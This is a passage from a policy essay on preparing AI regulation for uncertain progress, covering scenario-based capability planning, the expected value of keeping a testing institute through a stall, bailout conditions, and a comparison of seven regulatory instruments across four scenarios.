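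In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) comes close to Thierer's position on the development of AI, though he accepts rules on how people use it. Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, argues that inspectors cannot find a software project as they can find a uranium plant, and that countries abandon agreements once they become burdensome. He also thinks too many people benefit from AI for any government to hold it back for long. He rejects approval before release, but would make developers keep records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and show them to a government body in confidence. Koonin, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Winter and Bullock therefore all support incident records, though they agree on little else.

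### Planning without a forecast

Governments can prepare without first settling how fast AI will improve. The OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries, has published scenarios to 2030 that range from a plateau to acceleration. According to Xavier, the OECD found too little evidence to rule any of them out.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from military planners, who list what their forces must be able to do across many possible wars instead of preparing for the likeliest one. Britain's national risk assessment works the other way. It ranks dangers by likelihood and impact, and leaves out emerging ones that are more than two years off or less likely than once in 100,000 years. For AI, capability-based planning would have four steps:

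1. Planners write a set of scenarios that differ as much as possible. Mengesha's team chose four dangers: engineered disease, cyberattack, loss of control over AI, and seizure of power. Within each they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. This produced 28 scenarios.
2. They list what a government might have to do, each time pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "a model in use". The team listed 65 such powers.
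3. For each power and scenario, they ask whether the power would apply, whether officials could use it in time without preparing, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects.
4. They choose a rule for setting priorities. One rule favours powers that help in many scenarios and seldom backfire. Another favours powers that only the worst scenarios require.

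The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 powers. Getting government institutions moving and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every ranking rule, so a government could start there without first agreeing how likely each danger is. When the team counted only powers that would decisively stop a crisis, containing a model already in use came first, at 32% of scenarios, and getting institutions moving fell to 4%. In some loss-of-control scenarios a government would need 12 of the 13 powers at once, so a gap in any of them could ruin the response.

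Two of the recommendations cost little. A government can name a lead agency for each kind of crisis, and check that it has working contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators.

Mengesha and colleagues admit that most of the scenarios fit rapid progress better than slow progress. Planners could correct this by adding scenarios such as a bankrupt developer selling its models to an unknown buyer, or a sudden advance two years after the testers have found other jobs. The method also doesn't cover how much to spend while waiting.

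### What is idle capacity worth?

Suppose a testing body costs $100 million a year, somewhat more than Britain now spends on AISI, and a stall lasts ten years. Keeping the body open throughout would cost $1 billion. If there is a 10% chance of a rebound, keeping it open is worth the money if being unprepared would cost more than an extra $10 billion, because 10% of $10 billion is $1 billion.

For comparison, the White House estimated that NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine that spread around the world in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage. Only the damage that a prepared government would have prevented counts here. Keeping the body is worth the cost when p × e × L is greater than c × T, where p is the chance of a rebound, L is the loss, e is the share of that loss the body would prevent, c is the yearly cost and T is the length of the stall in years. The table shows how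 large the loss must be for the $1 billion to pay off.

| Chance of a rebound | Body prevents all of the loss | Body prevents half | Body prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |

A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 would cost more than any figure in the table, since the American response alone cost trillions. A wave of AI-assisted fraud might cost more than only the smallest figure. The answer depends heavily on which danger the body is guarding against. Winter and Bullock's 95% argument leaves out the size of the loss and the share of it that the spending would prevent. Without these, the argument would justify almost any project with a small chance of helping.

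Keeping the body open costs more than it saves on average if a rebound is very unlikely and the preventable loss is modest. With a 1% chance of a rebound and a preventable loss of $10 billion, the expected saving is $100 million against a cost of $1 billion, so taxpayers would lose $900 million on average.

Keeping the old body open is also not worth the money if there would be time to rebuild. Suppose a rebound came with two years' notice, and the government could set up a new body in that time for $300 million. Closing the old one would then cost only $30 million on average. But a rebound in AI could come with far less warning. Officials also need to estimate e honestly. A body that has lost its best staff and still uses old tests may belong in the right-hand column, even though it has the budget of the left-hand one.

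A smaller body may be better value. Suppose $30 million a year kept a core of experienced staff, current tests and contacts with developers, and that this core would prevent 60% as much damage as the full body. With a 10% chance of a rebound and a preventable loss of $10 billion, the full body would only break even, while the core would save $300 million on average after its own costs. The full body would be the better choice only if the preventable loss exceeded $17.5 billion. The 60% is a guess, but experienced staff are harder to replace quickly than computers or office space.

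The break-even loss also falls if the full body does useful work during the lull. If its advice on present-day hacking were worth $60 million a year to hospitals and banks, waiting for a rebound would cost a net $40 million a year, and the break-even loss would drop from $10 billion to $4 billion.

### Where each position fails

Building capacity first works until a company refuses to cooperate or, as happened to the American centre, officials tell the testers to stop publishing. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their programme because a government could abuse them. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. The worry is reasonable, but leaving these powers out means that legislators might have to write the most dangerous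 ones during a crisis. A narrow power enacted in advance, such as a 60-day delay for one model while officials examine it, is harder to abuse than a broad one that Congress passes in a panic.

Strict rules passed when alarm is at its peak can provoke a backlash. The United States banned the sale of alcohol from January 1920, after a long temperance campaign that gained strength during the First World War. The Depression made the jobs and taxes from a legal drinks trade look valuable, and the ban ended in December 1933. Most states replaced it with licences for sellers, and those systems still exist. A ban on advanced AI could meet similar opposition in a market correction, when critics could point to laid-off workers and falling tax receipts. If the ban were in the same law as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all three might be repealed.

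Some strict rules passed in moments of alarm last. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of babies abroad to be born with deformed limbs, Congress required drug makers to prove that their products worked before selling them, and the requirement is still in force. But the public had seen the harm, and established drug makers came to benefit from a system that gave doctors confidence in their products. No comparable disaster led to AI safety rules, and the companies they bind have not yet gained much from them.

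Resilience works poorly for irreversible decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously encouraging open models, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. But a government cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. That matters little if the stall lasts, because open models would soon match the best closed ones. If progress rebounds, the first open release of a much stronger model could be the most harmful mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected automated bug-finding to help defenders more than attackers, but Britain's surge of AI-assisted attacks in November suggests that many defenders have yet to benefit.

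Relying on ordinary law works best when there is a victim who can sue. Courts do little about harm that has not happened yet, and a government that had collected no information would have to write its first rules after an accident, knowing as little as Romano describes. Opponents of regulation could then face harsher rules than they would have faced earlier. Winter and Bullock add that relying on ordinary law depends on doubting that AI will become very powerful, since almost nobody would leave private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market.

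Carlsmith acknowledges a weakness in his position, which is that limits on computing power do not stop people from finding better methods. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability halves about every eight months. If the leaders paused while this trend continued, a rogue developer with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow the research too, so he thinks a well-run international agreement could delay this by at least a few years. Without an agreement, a country that paused alone would mainly lose its lead.

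### Preparing for a crash

In *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* (November 2025), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, proposes ways to prepare for a market correction. Utilities are building power plants and lines for data centres, and households could end up paying for them if the data centres close. MacCarthy would put data centres in a separate class of customers, charge them in advance for connecting to the grid, and make them post bonds or guarantee minimum payments. He also wants officials to plan now for buying abandoned power facilities and putting them to public use. He would support the use of AI in health care, schools and public services instead of the search for ever larger models.

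MacCarthy wrote that the underlying models were "probably about as good as they are going to get", but they have improved rapidly since. His electricity plan still makes sense, because a bond costs a healthy company little and protects households if the company fails. His plan to support everyday uses instead of larger models depends much more on that forecast.

He did not discuss safety rules, but regulators could apply his method to them. Owners of American nuclear plants already have to set money aside to dismantle them. Regulators could likewise make a frontier developer pay in advance for what its bankruptcy would require: secure storage of its models, a year of monitoring for misuse, and the transfer of its incident records to the government. Developers could afford this in scenario A, but it would be too late to require it once a company was failing in scenario B.

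### Safety conditions on public money

A company that needs public money has a strong reason to accept conditions, but people already disagree about whether governments should offer it. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* counts direct federal investments, tax breaks for data centres and help with foreign sales as the start of a bailout. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) makes the same complaint about a bill to speed up construction permits. President Trump told reporters in June that the public should share in the AI companies, an idea Senator Sanders also supports (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). In October he said the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

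When a government lends to an AI company or buys its shares, it could attach safety duties. The company would have to let public testers examine its unreleased models, protect those models from theft, and pass the same duties on to any buyer.

Earlier rescues show how to make such conditions last. In 2020 Congress paid US airlines to keep their staff until the end of September. When the condition expired, American Airlines and United furloughed about 32,000 people. In May 2009, while the government was rescuing General Motors and Chrysler, carmakers accepted stricter fuel-economy standards and got the single national rule they wanted. The standards applied to every carmaker and did not end when the government sold its last General Motors shares in 2013. Safety conditions for AI would last longer if Congress put them into a general law while the industry was asking for help.

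There are good objections to attaching conditions to a rescue. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to refuse the industry public money under any circumstances. Respectable conditions could make a bad rescue easier to pass. A government that owned shares in a developer would also lose money whenever its regulator delayed a model. And there may be no rescue at all. Leicht warns that if AI became unpopular, the government might stop promoting and buying it, which would make a crash worse.

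Buying the assets of failed companies, as Asad Ramzanali proposes in *After the AI Crash* (2026), would avoid some of these problems. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* summarises his plan, in which federally funded research centres would buy bankrupt data centres and offer their computing power to the public. Shareholders would not be bailed out, and a testing body could run its evaluations on some of the machines. The government would have to buy the data centres before their chips went out of date.

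### Seven instruments in four scenarios

The table rates how useful each of the main instruments would be in the four scenarios. Costs are for a country with several frontier developers.

| Instrument | Cost | A: progress and money continue | B: progress continues, money falls | C: lasting stall | D: stall, then rebound | Likely political support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Low: forms and a few officials | High: new kinds of failure keep appearing | High: companies cut corners | Medium: existing models still cause harm | High: old reports give a baseline | Broad: already law in California, New York and the EU |
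| Whistleblower protection | Very low: nothing to do until someone reports | High: staff see dangers first | High: layoffs make people afraid to speak | Medium: fewer new dangers to report | High: staff learn of a jump before outsiders | Broad: few people openly defend retaliation |
| Compute threshold | Low: companies count their own computation | Medium: better methods slip under it | Low: training budgets stay below it while models improve | Low: cheap chips bring in small developers | Low, unless someone has updated it | Fair now, weaker once it covers startups |
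| Capability trigger | Low until a model crosses the line | High: covers only dangerous models | Medium: safeguards strain weak companies | High for its price: companies pay mostly for tests | High, if officials have rehearsed | Good in quiet years, contested once it applies |
| Audits | Medium: outside experts every year | High: outsiders catch what companies miss | High, if companies have paid in advance | Low: findings repeat | Medium: auditors know the company but not the new model | Fair: some leading developers have asked for them |
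| Licensing | High: every release waits | High, if officials keep up | Medium: officials may approve a failing company's model to save jobs | Low: delays with little danger to prevent | High: can stop the first dangerous model | Weak outside moments of alarm |
| Safety institute | $10 million to $100 million a year | High: tests new models | High: can hire laid-off experts | Medium: still useful against hacking | High, if it has kept its staff | Broad but shallow: few voters would notice a cut |

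Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are worth having in every scenario, mainly because they cost little. Current whistleblower rules have gaps. Winter and Bullock note that SB 53's new protections cover only staff whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks. A bipartisan Senate bill from Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, would protect anyone who reports a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if nobody had broken a law. Reports are of little use unless someone can act on them. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reporting duties in Europe, California and New York all assume that an official receiving the reports can find the cause and contain the damage. A government that requires reports should therefore also fund the institute.

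Licensing is the hardest to judge because it is most valuable in D and least valuable in C, which look the same during the stall. Congress could get around this with a capability trigger, a law passed now that lets officials withhold approval only from models that tests show have crossed a danger line. Developers would then face little delay during a stall, and officials would not need a new law if progress picked up again. This would give Carlsmith the brakes he wants, though Narayanan and Kapoor might still object to any such power. The government could, however, justify each use of it with a test result instead of a disputed forecast.

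Audits could drop from yearly to every third year once progress had been flat for long enough, and return to yearly as soon as any model set a clear new record. The law should fix that schedule in advance, because companies would otherwise ask for fewer audits when they had the least money and auditors had the least political support.

Compute thresholds do worst, but regulators using the other instruments still need a simple way to decide which companies to look at first. They can use an adjustable compute threshold backed by a spending test, provided it is not the only thing that determines whether the rules cover a dangerous model.

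Public attention is high in December 2026, so legislators can now pass the two powers that will be hardest to win later: the power to compel testing and the dormant power to withhold approval. They should keep these powers in a separate law from any outright ban. The institute's yearly budget would still be vulnerable to cuts, which is a reason to fund part of it from fees that developers pay in advance.
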